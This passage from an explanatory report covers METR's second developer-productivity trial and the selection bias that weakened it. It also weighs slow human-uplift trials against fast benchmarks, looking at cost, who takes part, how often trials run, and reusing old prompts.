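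METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that work through a task by themselves. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and the returning developers' interval slightly overlaps the first trial's. The figures alone are therefore weak evidence of a change, even though the returning developers' estimate is 37 points lower than the first trial's.

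METR thinks the true gain is larger than the trial measured, because developers had begun to avoid working without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks to avoid being assigned to do them without AI. If a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save six minutes on each of eight and 50 minutes on each of the other two, the true saving is about 25%. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the researchers measure 10%.

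The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably deterred more people. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took. METR calls its estimate unreliable and is redesigning the study. In a later progress report, METR (2026) nevertheless describes the new data as suggesting "material acceleration" from more recent models. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early 2025 and is very weak evidence about the tools programmers use now.

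### Speed against validity

A benchmark can score a new model within days, but the laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, including preparation. One of the trial's organisers notes in a METR post (2026) that four new leading models came out while it was running. Participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end, and the paper followed six months after that. Breda and colleagues' study had the same problem. It ran until April 2026, but its user-led version was based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already an old model.

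Cost is a smaller obstacle to these trials than one might expect. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and the METR post estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The post attributes the scarcity of such trials to a shortage of people who can organise them. Once participants are in place, testing another model adds little to the cost.

Finding the right participants may be harder. A trial can be sound for the people it tested and still mislead readers interested in other people. Hong and colleagues tested novices because the fear was that models would give untrained people a skill they lacked. Their trial does not measure the danger of a team of experts designing something new. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before. The developer trial had the reverse limitation, since its participants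 knew their projects so well that the tools had little to add.

The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks for the models released in between. The trials would show how well benchmark scores carry over to real work. This is sensible, but estimating that relation would take several trials, and many benchmarks are already saturated. The plan also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial reveals a problem, which it cannot do for a model it has published for anyone to download.

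Records from old trials could fill some of the gap. The questions novices typed in 2025 are vague and leave out important details, as real users' questions do. Researchers can put them to each new model within hours to test its advice, without recruiting anyone. But a real person who got better advice would have asked something different next, and researchers cannot tell from the records whether that person could then have done the work by hand.
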